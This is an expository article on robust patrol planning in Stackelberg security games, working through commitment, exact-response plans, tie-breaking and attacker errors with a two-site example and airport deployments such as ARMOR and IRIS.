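# Robust patrol planning when the attacker's response is uncertain

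## The patrol problem and its basic terms

Patrol planning becomes a problem in game theory when a security force cannot guard everything and an attacker can study what it does guard. Researchers model this situation as a Stackelberg security game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets where one firm sets its output before its rival does. In the security version, the defender leads by committing to a patrol plan, and the attacker follows by observing the plan and then picking one site to attack. The defender's best plan depends on which site the attacker will pick, and the defender has to predict that from limited knowledge of the attacker's aims.

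### Why the defender randomises and commits

Patrols are scarce. In January 2009 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that US airlines operated about 29,000 flights a day, and the Federal Air Marshal Service could place armed officers on only some of them. If the schedule is fixed, an attacker needs only to find a gap in it. Schedules that people make by hand tend to have gaps too, because people are bad at inventing random sequences. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes how police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) used to rotate their road checkpoints in a cycle with some random changes. The old schedules never repeated a checkpoint on two consecutive days, so anyone who saw today's checkpoint knew one road that would be clear tomorrow. The air marshals had a similar weakness, and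 a July 2006 review recommended that they choose flights less predictably. GAO later examined the review and found its methods reasonable.

But giving every site equal odds of a patrol wastes patrols on places that matter little. Setting the odds in proportion to each site's value does better, but still ignores how the attacker reacts to them. The defender needs to choose the odds with that reaction in mind, which leads to the idea of commitment.

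In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) show the value of commitment using a game where each player has two actions. Each cell below lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader: Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Suppose both players move at once. Top gives the leader a higher payoff than Bottom whatever the follower does (2 rather than 1, or 4 rather than 3), so the leader plays Top. The follower can work this out, so it plays Left, and the leader gets 2. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

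If the leader commits to Bottom and the follower sees this, the follower gets 2 from Right and 0 from Left, so it goes Right and the leader gets 3. The leader does better by committing to play Top half the time. The follower then expects 0.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so it still goes Right, and the leader's average payoff rises to 3.5. If the leader plays Top with probability p, the follower expects p from Left and 2(1 − p) from Right, so it prefers Right as long as p is below two-thirds. The leader's expected payoff, 3 + p, rises with p over that range. The leader therefore does best by pushing the follower almost to the point of switching, which causes much of the trouble with these plans.

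Two conditions must hold for this to work. First, the leader must be bound by the commitment. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out for a game of the same shape that announcing Bottom without being bound to it achieves nothing, because the leader would gain by switching back to Top and the follower would expect it. Second, the follower must see the odds but not the result of the draw. If the follower saw the coin land, the leader would get 2 after Top and 3 after Bottom, an average of 2.5, which is worse than committing to Bottom. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) states the general rule for network monitoring: a random plan can beat the best fixed one only if the attacker reacts to the probabilities and not to the day's draw. At an airport, the attacker may know how often the dogs visit each terminal but not where they will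 be this morning.

Committing to a single action can leave the leader badly off. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who commits to "rock" will lose to "paper". Committing to probabilities over several actions is safer. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as in the game where both players move at once. This is because the leader can always commit to its equilibrium strategy from the simultaneous game, and a follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour will leave the leader no worse off.

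### Does the attacker really watch?

Some evidence suggests that attackers watch their targets before they attack. According to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, international terrorists usually began planning four to six months before an attack, and their earliest preparations seem to have involved surveillance near the target. The Institute called the surveillance data preliminary and inconclusive. It also found that most environmental terrorists began planning within six days of the attack, which leaves little time to learn the probabilities behind a patrol schedule.

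Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out that some attackers may act without watching the patrols first, since watching takes time and money and undercover officers are hard to spot. Their main result is that if a patrol that can guard several sites is always allowed to guard only some of them, the best plan against a watching attacker is also a Nash equilibrium plan against one who does not watch. The defender then need not find out which kind of attacker is coming, provided that an attacker who does not watch plays an equilibrium strategy. Patrols at LAX meet the condition on guarding fewer sites, since each checkpoint or dog team covers one place, but air marshal patrols do not, because a marshal has to fly a whole tour and return to base.

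Caution is another reason to assume that the attacker observes the patrols. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) argue this way in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, which discusses audits of the human feedback that trains AI models, because a policy that holds up when part of it leaks will probably hold up when less does. That seems right, but it addresses only uncertainty about what the attacker knows, and planners can still be wrong about what the attacker will do with that knowledge.

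### Sites, coverage and payoffs

A *site* is anything the attacker can choose to attack, such as a terminal, a road or a flight. The *coverage* of a site is the probability that a patrol is there, and a *plan* is a list of coverages that the available patrols can deliver. If a defender guards sites 1 and 2 on a randomly chosen half of the days and sites 2 and 3 on the other half, the coverages are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Two patrols that can each guard one site cannot deliver coverages that add up to more than 2. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, shows that restrictions on routes rule out more lists.

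The standard model gives each player two payoffs per site, one for an attack that meets a patrol and one for an attack that does not. It assumes that a patrol at the attacked site always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. It also assumes that nothing else about the schedule matters. If someone attacks terminal 1 while it is unguarded, the harm is the same whether the patrol was at terminal 2 or terminal 3. This second assumption lets a short list of coverages stand in for an enormous number of possible schedules.

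A player's *expected payoff* at a site is then an average weighted by coverage:

expected payoff = coverage × (payoff with a patrol) + (1 − coverage) × (payoff without one)

The attacker's *best response* to a plan is the site where the attacker's own expected payoff is highest.

### The two-site game

One small game is enough to compare all the methods that follow. The defender has one patrol and two sites, A and B. The attacker must attack one of the sites.

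| Site | Attacker, no patrol | Attacker, patrol | Defender, no patrol | Defender, patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | +6 | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| **B** | +4 | −6 | −10 | −8 |

Let c be the coverage of A. There is only one patrol, so B has coverage 1 − c, and an attacker at B meets no patrol with probability c. The four expected payoffs are straight lines in c:

- attacker at A: 6(1 − c) − 4c = **6 − 10c**
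- attacker at B: 4c − 6(1 − c) = **10c − 6**
- defender at A: −2(1 − c) + 2c = **4c − 2**
- defender at B: −10c − 8(1 − c) = **−8 − 2c**

The defender most fears an attack on B, which might be a crowded hall where an attacker does terrible harm even if he meets a patrol. Guarding B all the time improves the defender's result there only from −10 to −8. The patrol therefore helps far more by making B unattractive, so that the attacker chooses A, than by stopping attacks at B.

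At c = 0.5, the attacker expects 1 at A and −1 at B, so the best response is A, and the defender gets 0. At c = 0.9, the attacker expects −3 at A and 3 at B, so the best response is B, and the defender gets −9.8. Somewhere between these two values of c, the attacker switches from A to B, and the defender's result drops abruptly.

A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The two-site game is *general-sum*, meaning the payoffs need not cancel. For example, if the attacker hits A when no patrol is there, the attacker gains 6 and the defender loses only 2. Jain and colleagues also made the airport's game general-sum, because an attacker who gets caught may still value the publicity. Korzhyk and colleagues add that the cost of mounting an attack can matter a lot to the attacker and hardly at all to the defender.

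In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistake can't hurt the defender, because the defender gains whatever the attacker loses. As Conitzer notes, the defender's best commitment in such a game is also the *maximin* plan, the one with the best guaranteed result whatever the attacker does. In a general-sum game, a mistake can hurt both players. At c = 0.5, an attacker who picks B instead of A by mistake loses 2, and the defender's payoff falls from 0 to −9.

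### From the airport to the open question

LAX police were the first to use this kind of planning. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR to set road checkpoints and the routes of bomb-sniffing dogs. According to *Police behaving predictably*, an article in the police trade press, the checkpoint schedules went into routine use in February 2008, after a six-month trial. The air marshals followed in October 2009 with a program called IRIS, at first in a pilot on international flights. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that they revised their deployment strategy in March 2018, so the 2009 arrangements may be out of date. Later uses include port patrols by the US Coast Guard, ticket inspection on public transport and protection of wildlife from poachers (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026, *Pure or Unstable*).

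It is hard to say how well the early systems worked. Jain and colleagues report that LAX checkpoints turned up 30 drug offences in 2008, with ARMOR in use, against 4 in the fifteen months or so before it arrived. They warn against reading much into this, since the number of checkpoints also varied. Drug finds are also a poor measure of protection against terrorists. Their simulations with the airport's own game models look more impressive. Three dog teams on the computed plan earned the defender an average of 1.11, while six teams placed with equal odds earned −1.47. But the simulated attacker always plays a best response and breaks ties in the defender's favour, so these results show how good the plan is only if that prediction is right.

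Whether a patrol plan is right depends on estimates of the attackers' payoffs that nobody can check. Security officers and other experts make these estimates because they cannot ask the attackers. The air marshals' model needed 10,284 payoff values for one week of flights in a single region. Its designers cut the experts' task to 114 entries by having them score features of flights instead of individual flights, but the values still depend on the experts' judgement. Pita and colleagues argue that even if the payoff estimates were perfect, a human attacker might misjudge the odds after watching only a few patrols, or might not pick the best site.

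The danger extends beyond awkward examples like the two-site game. Bulinski and colleagues proved that in leader–follower games with the leader's payoffs drawn at random, the best commitment almost always either involves no randomness or leaves the follower another equally good reply that is worse for the leader. Patrol plans are deliberately random, so the second case is the relevant one. A defender who only partly knows the attacker's likely response must still commit to a plan, and must decide how much of the payoff expected under the best prediction to give up for protection in case that prediction is wrong.

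## Computing the plan for an attacker who responds exactly

The standard calculation assumes that the attacker plays a best response and breaks ties in the defender's favour. The defender's best plan under these assumptions is the *exact-response plan*, known technically as the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*.

### One linear program for each site

This plan is awkward to compute because the defender's result jumps whenever a small change in coverage sends the attacker to a different site. In 2006, Conitzer and Sandholm got around the jumps by solving a separate problem for each response the attacker might make. In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk describe this as the standard approach.

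For each site t, the planner considers only the plans under which t is a best response. The attacker attacks t under all of these plans, so the defender's result changes smoothly with the plan and the best one is easy to find. The planner then compares the solutions for all sites and keeps the best.

Each of these problems is a *linear program*, meaning that the quantity to maximise and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Let c(s) be the coverage of site s, D(s) the defender's expected payoff from an attack there, and V(s) the attacker's. With n sites and m patrols that can each guard one site, the program for site t is:

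- maximise **D(t)**
- subject to **V(t) ≥ V(s)** for every other site s
- **0 ≤ c(s) ≤ 1** for every site s
- **c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n) ≤ m**

The first constraint makes t a best response, and the other two ensure that the patrols can carry out the plan. If patrols follow fixed routes, the unknowns become the route probabilities, and a site's coverage is the total probability of the routes that pass it.

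Together, the programs cover every plan, because every plan has at least one best response and so satisfies the constraints of at least one program. If a program has no solution, the attacker would never choose that site, and the defender can skip that program. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, note that the procedure runs in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the game. Conitzer and Korzhyk showed how to merge the programs into one.

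The two-site game needs two programs:

- **For A:** maximise 4c − 2, subject to 6 − 10c ≥ 10c − 6. The constraint simplifies to c ≤ 0.6. The objective rises with c, so the solution is c = 0.6, with a value of 0.4.
- **For B:** maximise −8 − 2c, subject to 10c − 6 ≥ 6 − 10c. Now c must be at least 0.6. The objective falls with c, so the solution is again c = 0.6, with a value of −9.2.

The better value is 0.4, so the exact-response plan covers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

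### Several types of attacker

A police force may face attackers with different aims, and it has to choose one plan before it knows which is coming. Researchers model this as a *Bayesian* Stackelberg game, in which the defender assigns a probability to each type of attacker. Conitzer and Sandholm's method still works if the defender treats all the types as one combined attacker, whose response is a list naming a site for each type. But the number of lists grows exponentially with the number of types. Eight terminals and five types give 8⁵, or 32,768, lists, and each needs its own linear program.

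The LAX police used a method called DOBSS, short for Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver, which avoids the lists. Pita and colleagues set it out in full. For each type and each site, DOBSS has a variable q that equals 1 if that type attacks that site and 0 if it doesn't. Each type attacks exactly one site. Another variable, a, stands for the highest expected payoff that the type can get. A single constraint then ties them together, where M is a very large number:

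**0 ≤ a − (the type's expected payoff at the site) ≤ (1 − q) × M**

The left half makes a at least as large as the payoff at every site. Where q is 0, the right half lets a exceed the site's payoff by as much as M, so it has no effect. Where q is 1, it allows no gap, so the payoff must equal a and the site must be a best response.

The defender maximises her average payoff over the attacker types, weighted by their probabilities. This average isn't linear because it multiplies the probabilities in the plan by the q variables, but DOBSS makes the problem linear by replacing each product with a new variable. Since the q variables must be whole numbers, the result is a *mixed-integer* linear program. Eight terminals and five types need only 40 of these yes-or-no variables. The problem is still NP-hard when there are several types, so some large cases may take an impractically long time.

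The constraint also lets the solver break ties in the defender's favour without a separate rule. If two sites tie, setting q to 1 at either of them satisfies the constraint. The solver chooses the q variables together with the plan to maximise the defender's average, so it selects whichever tied site is better for the defender.

### What happens at the tie

At c = 0.6 the attacker expects 0 from both A and B and has no reason to prefer either, but the defender does much better if the attacker chooses one rather than the other.

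| Attacker's choice at c = 0.6 | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Attacks A | 0.4 |
| Chooses A or B with equal odds | −4.4 |
| Attacks B | −9.2 |

This is also why both programs returned the same plan with such different values. They disagree only about where an indifferent attacker will go.

A small error in the payoff estimates can break the tie against the defender. Suppose the attacker values a successful attack on B at 4.1 instead of 4. At c = 0.6 the attacker then expects 0.06 from B and 0 from A, and so attacks B. No expert could estimate a terrorist's payoffs that precisely. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) note more generally in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* that a slight change in the follower's payoffs, or a slightly suboptimal response, can sharply reduce the leader's payoff.

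The defender's loss from this mistake can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the defender's payoffs at B were −1,000 without a patrol and −998 with one. The program for A doesn't contain those numbers, so the exact-response plan would still be c = 0.6 with a predicted value of 0.4, but an attack on B would now give −999.2. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) also warns that wrongly assuming favourable tie-breaking can reduce the leader's payoff by an arbitrary amount. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) shows that even against an attacker who rarely errs, the best plan need not resemble the exact-response plan.

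### Why the best plan ends on a tie

Optimising the plan leads to ties in the attacker's preferences. Suppose that under some plan the attacker strictly prefers site t, and that the defender can still move some coverage to t from elsewhere. If the move is small enough, the attacker still chooses t, and the defender does better because a patrol at the attacked site always helps the defender. The original plan was therefore not the best one. The defender can keep improving the plan this way until another site becomes equally attractive to the attacker or there is no more coverage to move.

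The same thing happens in the leader–follower table in the previous section. At the switching point, where the leader plays Top with probability two-thirds, the leader gets 3.67 if the follower chooses Right and 1.67 if the follower chooses Left.

With more sites, more of them tie as the attacker's best target. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, give an example with one patrol and four sites. The defender's best plan covers the sites with probabilities 4/15, 1/5, 4/15 and 4/15, and all four are then equally good for the attacker. The paper describes ties as a recurring feature of security games, and some fast algorithms rely on them.

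### Shifting the coverage slightly

The usual defence of the exact-response plan is that the defender can break the tie by changing the coverages slightly. Guo and colleagues trace this argument to a 2004 report by von Stengel and Zamir on leader–follower games in general. Kiekintveld and colleagues applied it to security games in 2009, and many later papers repeated it.

The argument is correct in the two-site game if the attacker responds exactly. If the defender lowers c from 0.6 to 0.599, the attacker expects 0.01 from A and −0.01 from B. The attacker then strictly prefers A, and the defender gets 0.396, almost the full 0.4. The defender can get as close to 0.4 as desired without relying on the attacker to break ties in the defender's favor.

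But an attacker has to notice that difference of 0.02, in a game whose payoffs run from −6 to +6. Suppose an attacker watches for 30 days, each with its own random draw, and takes the share of days with a patrol at A as the true coverage. If the patrol is at A on 19 days or more, B looks better. At c = 0.599 this happens about 43% of the time, and the defender's average result is about −3.7. Watching for a year doesn't help, because the margin is still too thin to detect and the chance of picking B is about 46%.

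A larger shift does better against the attacker who watches for 30 days. At c = 0.5 the predicted value falls to 0, but this attacker picks B only about 10% of the time, and the defender averages about −0.9. So the defender should give up some predicted value for a margin the attacker will notice. The usual defence doesn't help choose that margin, because it treats any difference as large enough.

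### When patrols follow fixed routes

Sometimes no shift in coverage works, however sharp the attacker is. The defender has to lower a site's coverage relative to the others to break a tie in its favour, and a fixed route may make this impossible. Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with one patrol that either follows a route past sites 1, 2 and 3 or guards site 4.

| Site | Attacker, no patrol | Attacker, patrol | Defender, no patrol | Defender, patrol |
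|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| **3** | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

Let x be the probability that the patrol takes the route. The attacker expects 1 − 2x at site 1, 2 − 4x at site 2, 3 − 6x at site 3 and 12x − 8 at site 4. At x = 0.5, the first three sites are worth 0 to the attacker and site 4 is worth −2. The defender would much prefer an attack on site 2, which gives the defender 50, so the exact-response plan is x = 0.5 with a predicted value of 50.

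The defender can't make the attacker strictly prefer site 2. If x drops below 0.5, site 3 becomes the best target, and if x rises above 0.5, site 1 beats the other two on the route. Site 2 is a best response only at x = 0.5, where it ties with two sites that give the defender 0. A better plan sets x just above 9/14 (about 0.643), so that the attacker strictly prefers site 4 and the defender gets nearly 8.8. That's much less than 50, but the defender can expect to get it from an attacker who responds exactly.

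If the patrol could occasionally skip site 2 while still visiting sites 1 and 3, the usual defence would work again. Coverage of site 2 would fall a little, the attacker would strictly prefer that site, and the defender would get almost 50. Guo and colleagues prove that if patrols may always skip sites on their routes, and the plan gives the predicted target some coverage, a small change to the plan can make that target the attacker's strict best choice. Korzhyk and colleagues also needed patrols to be able to skip sites, a condition that airport checkpoints meet and air marshal tours don't.

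To find out how often the defence fails, Guo and colleagues generated random games with 400 to 800 sites and three to five patrols on fixed routes. Across ten settings of 50 games each, the exact-response value was higher than the defender could secure by small shifts in 18% to 38% of the games. In 4% to 26% of them, a different plan would have secured more. These rates may not carry over to real patrols, because the payoffs were whole numbers between −5 and 5, which makes identical sites more common than finer estimates would. Overstated values can do harm even when the plan is the right one, since an agency might use them to decide how many patrols to buy.

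The defender can fix this problem by solving one more linear program for each site, to find the largest margin by which the attacker can prefer that site to every other. The smallest of these margins is the game's *inducibility gap*, which later determines how much the defender gives up for protection. If a site's margin isn't above zero, the defender generally drops it as a predicted target, though sites that always look identical to the attacker need to be treated as a group. The defender then computes the best plan for the remaining targets. In tests with up to 400 sites, Guo and colleagues found that this took almost the same time as the standard calculation. The method ensures that a favourable shift exists, but the shift can still be too small for a real attacker to notice.

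### Strong and weak equilibrium

One can instead assume that the attacker breaks ties against the defender, which gives the *weak* Stackelberg equilibrium. Pita and colleagues credit both forms to Leitmann, and the names "strong" and "weak" to Breton and colleagues. Coniglio and colleagues point out that the two assumptions bound the defender's result, since any other way of breaking ties gives something in between.

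A strong equilibrium always exists, but a weak one may not, and the two-site game has no weak equilibrium. For c below 0.6, the attacker chooses A and the defender gets 4c − 2, which rises towards 0.4. At c = 0.6, the attacker breaks the tie by choosing B, and the defender's result drops to −9.2. Above 0.6, it is lower still. The defender can improve any plan below 0.6 by moving c slightly closer to 0.6, so there is no best plan. The defender can get as close to 0.4 as desired but can never reach it, so 0.4 is called the *supremum*.

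This is more a technical problem than a practical one, because the defender can choose a plan that comes within, say, 0.01 of the supremum. Von Stengel and Zamir also found a way to compute the supremum using two linear programs for each possible response, as Coniglio and colleagues describe. The first checks whether the response stays optimal over a proper range of plans or only on a boundary, as with site 2 in the route example. If the response is optimal over a proper range, the second finds the best plan in that range.

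Researchers mostly use the strong form because it always exists, but that is a poor reason to believe that attackers break ties in the defender's favour. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, treats existence and tie-breaking as separate questions and also requires that the defender be able to bring about the favourable response through small changes to the plan.

Switching to the weak form wouldn't solve the larger problem either, because it protects the defender only when sites tie exactly. At c = 0.599 there is no tie, so both forms predict a defender payoff of 0.396, but an attacker who misjudges the sites by 0.02 can reduce it to −9.198.

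### When mistakes cannot hurt the defender

None of this matters in a zero-sum game, where the exact-response plan is also the maximin plan and the *ε-robust plan*, which has the best guaranteed result when the attacker may choose any site whose expected payoff is within ε of the best. Pita and colleagues prove the ε-robust equivalence by ordering the attacker's options, and the same argument shows that all three plans are the same.

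For any plan, let v be the attacker's expected payoff from a best response. The game is zero-sum, so the defender gets −v. Every other site gives the attacker at most v and the defender at least −v. The defender's worst result over all sites is therefore −v, which is the value the maximin calculation assigns to the plan. The worst result over the sites within ε of the best is also −v, because those sites include the best response. The exact-response value is −v too, because all sites that tie for best give the defender −v. Since the three calculations assign the same value to every plan, they pick the same plans as best.

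The two-site game illustrates this if the attacker's payoffs stay the same and the defender's become their exact opposites. The best plan is still c = 0.6, and the attacker is still indifferent, but the defender gets 0 from an attack on either site. If the defender chose c = 0.5 instead, they would get −1 from a correct attack on A and 1 from a mistaken attack on B.

The maximin plan also depends only on the defender's own payoffs, so in a zero-sum game the defender doesn't need to estimate the attacker's payoffs separately. The proof extends to any game in which, under every plan, the sites that are better for the attacker are worse for the defender. The original two-site game doesn't meet this condition, because the defender always prefers an attack on A, and so does the attacker when c is below 0.6. The predicted payoff of 0.4 depends on that shared preference, which disappears at the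 coverage the plan recommends.

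## Deciding which errors in the predicted response to guard against

A defender who gives up some of the predicted 0.4 for a safer margin has to decide how large an error to allow for, which depends on the source of the error. The defender may have the attacker's payoffs wrong, the attacker may reason imperfectly or misread the coverage, and the patrols may not go out as planned. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, object that earlier robust methods each handled only one kind of error, although defenders often face several at once. For each kind, the defender needs an *uncertainty set*, the range of payoffs, perceptions or responses that the plan should withstand.

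### Where the errors come from

Experts can often say that an attacker would rather hit a crowded terminal than a car park, but not by exactly how much. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) therefore gives each payoff a range instead of a single number. A probability distribution over the payoffs would require more evidence and, according to the paper, algorithms that are too slow for many applications. If attacks are frequent, the defender may be able to do without expert estimates. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) improves the plan by varying the patrols and observing how attackers respond, though terrorist attacks are too rare for this method.

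A defender who knows the attacker's payoffs can still mispredict the attacks if the attacker dislikes risk and the defender assumes otherwise. Sinha modelled this with data from Lobéké National Park. In the model, attackers who were more averse to risk spread their attacks over more sites, and the defender could gain by planning for that aversion.

Attackers still make errors of reasoning when everyone knows the payoffs and the coverage. Experiments with human players and records of past attacks give some idea of how large these errors are. The simplest uncertainty set is the tolerance ε that defines the ε-robust plan. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a set that requires only that the attacker be at least as likely to attack a better site as a worse one. With enough data, the defender can estimate the probability of each mistake, as in quantal response models.

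Attackers misread the coverage mainly because they see only a few patrols. Watching for longer would raise their risk of detection. In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, An, Kempe and colleagues (2012) give the example of an attacker who drives around the LAX entrances on 20 days to see which have checkpoints, then strikes a week later. The defender might learn from intelligence or expert advice how long an attacker will watch. The uncertainty set can then be the probability distribution of what 20 days would show, or just an interval of, say, 0.05 either side of each coverage probability. Attackers who have seen little may also lean towards assuming equal odds, a bias that Pita and colleagues built into their model.

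The defender has better evidence about failed patrols than about the other errors, because an agency can compare its patrol logs with its schedule. An interval around each planned coverage is again a natural choice, but here the error also changes the defender's payoffs. Suppose the plan is c = 0.6 and officers skip one B patrol in ten. The coverage of B is then 0.36, so an attacker who watches the patrols expects a payoff of 0.4 at B and 0 at A. He attacks B, and the defender gets −9.28.

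### Turning several errors into one tolerance

The defender can often replace separate payoff and perception errors with a single ε. Suppose the attacker's estimate of each site's expected payoff differs from the defender's by at most e. The attacker picks the site that looks best to him. At worst, the defender's figures put that site e below his estimate and the true favourite e above it. The chosen site therefore falls short of the best by at most 2e:

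**ε = 2e**

(Since an ε-optimal response falls short by strictly less than ε, the tolerance should be a hair larger if the defender wants to include exact ties.)

An expected payoff is a weighted average, so if every payoff at a site is off by at most α, the expected payoff is too. If the attacker misjudges a site's coverage by η, his expected payoff there shifts by η times the difference between his payoffs without and with a patrol. The two errors add up:

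**e = α + η × (payoff without a patrol − payoff with one)**

With several sites, the defender takes the largest e. If the attacker may also settle for a site that looks slightly worse to him than the best, the defender adds that shortfall to ε. Gan and colleagues use the same kind of conversion to cover all these causes with one tolerance. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) takes a related approach for several defenders and uses small changes in the attacker's payoffs to represent many sources of noise.

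In the two-site game, the attacker's margin for A over B is (6 − 10c) − (10c − 6), or 12 − 20c. The payoff difference is 10 at both sites, so misjudging c by 0.05 shifts each expected payoff by 0.5 and the margin by 1. If each payoff may also be off by 0.5, e is 1 and ε is 2. The plan c = 0.5 has a margin of 2, just enough to cover both errors.

When the defender knows which payoff is in doubt, an interval for that payoff can be better than the conversion, which can be needlessly cautious. Suppose an unpatrolled B might be worth as much as 8 to the attacker instead of 4. The margin becomes 12 − 24c, which at c = 0.5 is 0 instead of 2. The defender only needs to set c just below 0.5, for a payoff just below 0. The general formula with α = 4 gives ε = 8, which would require lowering c to 0.2, where the payoff is −1.2.

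The tolerance ε can't fully account for failed patrols either. It can allow for the change in the attacker's response, but the defender also has to recalculate the damage using the coverage actually delivered. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use both the patrol error and the observation error to widen the range of coverage the attacker might perceive, and lower the defender's own coverage by the patrol error alone.

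### When the attacker sees only some of the patrols

*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies how limiting the attacker's observations affects the exact-response plan. In its model, the defender knows the attacker's payoffs and commits to a random plan. The attacker sees N independent draws from that plan, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and chooses the best response to them.

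In one example, a defender plays a certain action with probability p. The defender gets p if the attacker thinks p is at most 0.5, and −p if the attacker thinks it is higher. The exact-response plan is p = 0.5, with a predicted payoff of 0.5. But after any odd number of observations, however large, the attacker has an even chance of overestimating p, so the defender averages 0.

More observations don't help because the plan is on the boundary between two responses. The observed share gets closer to the true probability as N grows, but it falls on the wrong side of the boundary about half the time. Muthukumar and Sahai proved this for games in which the defender has two actions and the attacker any number. If the exact-response plan is random and the defender's payoff jumps at that plan, the average payoff stays below the predicted one for all large enough N. In the limit, the defender loses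 at least half the jump. In the two-site game, the average falls to −4.4, the same as if an indifferent attacker chose by coin toss.

An attacker's mistake can also help the defender. Another of their examples adds a third response that is very good for the defender, but that the attacker chooses only if his estimate is far off. With few observations, this can make up for the mistakes that hurt the defender. But the chance of such an error shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, and with eight or more the defender gets no more than the predicted payoff.

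The result doesn't apply to zero-sum games, where the defender's payoff has no jump. In one such game, the defender averages 0.75 instead of the predicted 0.5 against an attacker who sees a single draw. *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) had already shown that a defender in a zero-sum security game gains little by planning for the exact number of observations. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the gain is at most on the order of √(ln(mdk)/k), where m is the number of patrols, d is the most sites one patrol can cover and k is the number of observations. The paper also gives a general-sum game in which the gain is close to 0.5 even when k is large.

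For general-sum games, Muthukumar and Sahai propose moving the plan away from the boundary, into the region where the attacker prefers the response the defender wants. The distance is proportional to (m/N)^p, where m is now roughly the number of sites and p is any number below one-half. As N grows, this distance shrinks more slowly than the sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√N, so it eventually becomes many times larger than the error. With more than two sites, the plan has to move away from several boundaries at once. Their method rescales the problem so that all the boundaries meeting at the exact-response plan are equally tight, then shrinks the plan towards the interior.

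They prove that the shortfall from the predicted payoff is at most of the order of

**(m/N)^p + e^(−K·N^(1−2p))**

where K is a positive constant that depends on the game, and logarithmic factors are left out. The first term is the price of moving away from the exact-response plan. The second is the chance that the attacker still chooses the wrong response. A larger p lowers the price but makes the second term shrink more slowly. The guarantee doesn't need favourable tie-breaking, but it does need N to be large compared with m, and the preferred response must stay best over a proper range of plans. The route example in the previous section, where site 2 is only ever tied for best, fails that last condition.

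The two-site game shows the rule at work with p = 0.4 and a distance of exactly N^(−0.4) below 0.6:

| Patrol days observed | Coverage of A under the rule | Defender's average under the rule | Defender's average at c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | −0.24 | −4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.15 | −4.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.30 | −4.4 |

Finding the best plan for a given N is NP-hard, but Muthukumar and Sahai show that even this plan can beat the predicted payoff by at most order 1/√N. A defender therefore gains little by misleading an attacker who watches for a long time, and does better to make the preferred target easy for him to recognise. In their simulations of random games with one patrol and five sites, the exact-response plan did badly on average, and the adjusted plans did much better even when N was very large.

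These guarantees matter less against a real attacker, who is unlikely to watch for 1,000 days. The rule also assumes the defender knows the attacker's payoffs exactly, so it covers only errors of perception.

### How large to make the set

When the attacker watches for only a short time, the defender can compare margins directly. In the table below, the attacker watches for 20 days, then attacks B if he saw the patrol at A on at least 13 of them and attacks A otherwise.

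| Coverage of A | Margin for A over B | Predicted payoff | Chance of an attack on B | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.4 | 42% | −3.6 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.2 | 25% | −2.1 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 13% | −1.2 |
| 0.40 | 4 | −0.4 | 2% | −0.6 |
| 0.30 | 6 | −0.8 | 0.1% | −0.8 |
| 0.20 | 8 | −1.2 | under 0.01% | −1.2 |

If the margin is too small, the defender gives up some payoff for protection and still suffers frequent attacks on B. A margin of 1 would protect against a misperception of 0.05, but the share of patrols seen in 20 days is often off by 0.1 or more. The drop in payoff is also rarely small enough to ignore. In the games Bulinski and colleagues considered, where the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly from −W to W, the probability that the best commitment is randomized and has a drop no larger than Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W.

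Too large a margin wastes coverage on B to prevent mistakes that almost never happen. In this game, each extra point of margin lowers the defender's payoff by 0.2, while an attack on B instead of A lowers it by about 9. An extra point is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of an attack on B by more than about 2 percentage points. Raising the margin from 2 to 4 easily meets this threshold, but raising it from 4 to 6 doesn't. No plan can achieve a margin above 12, since c can't go below 0. If the tolerance is larger than 12, the defender has to allow for an attack on B under every plan and can guarantee only −8.

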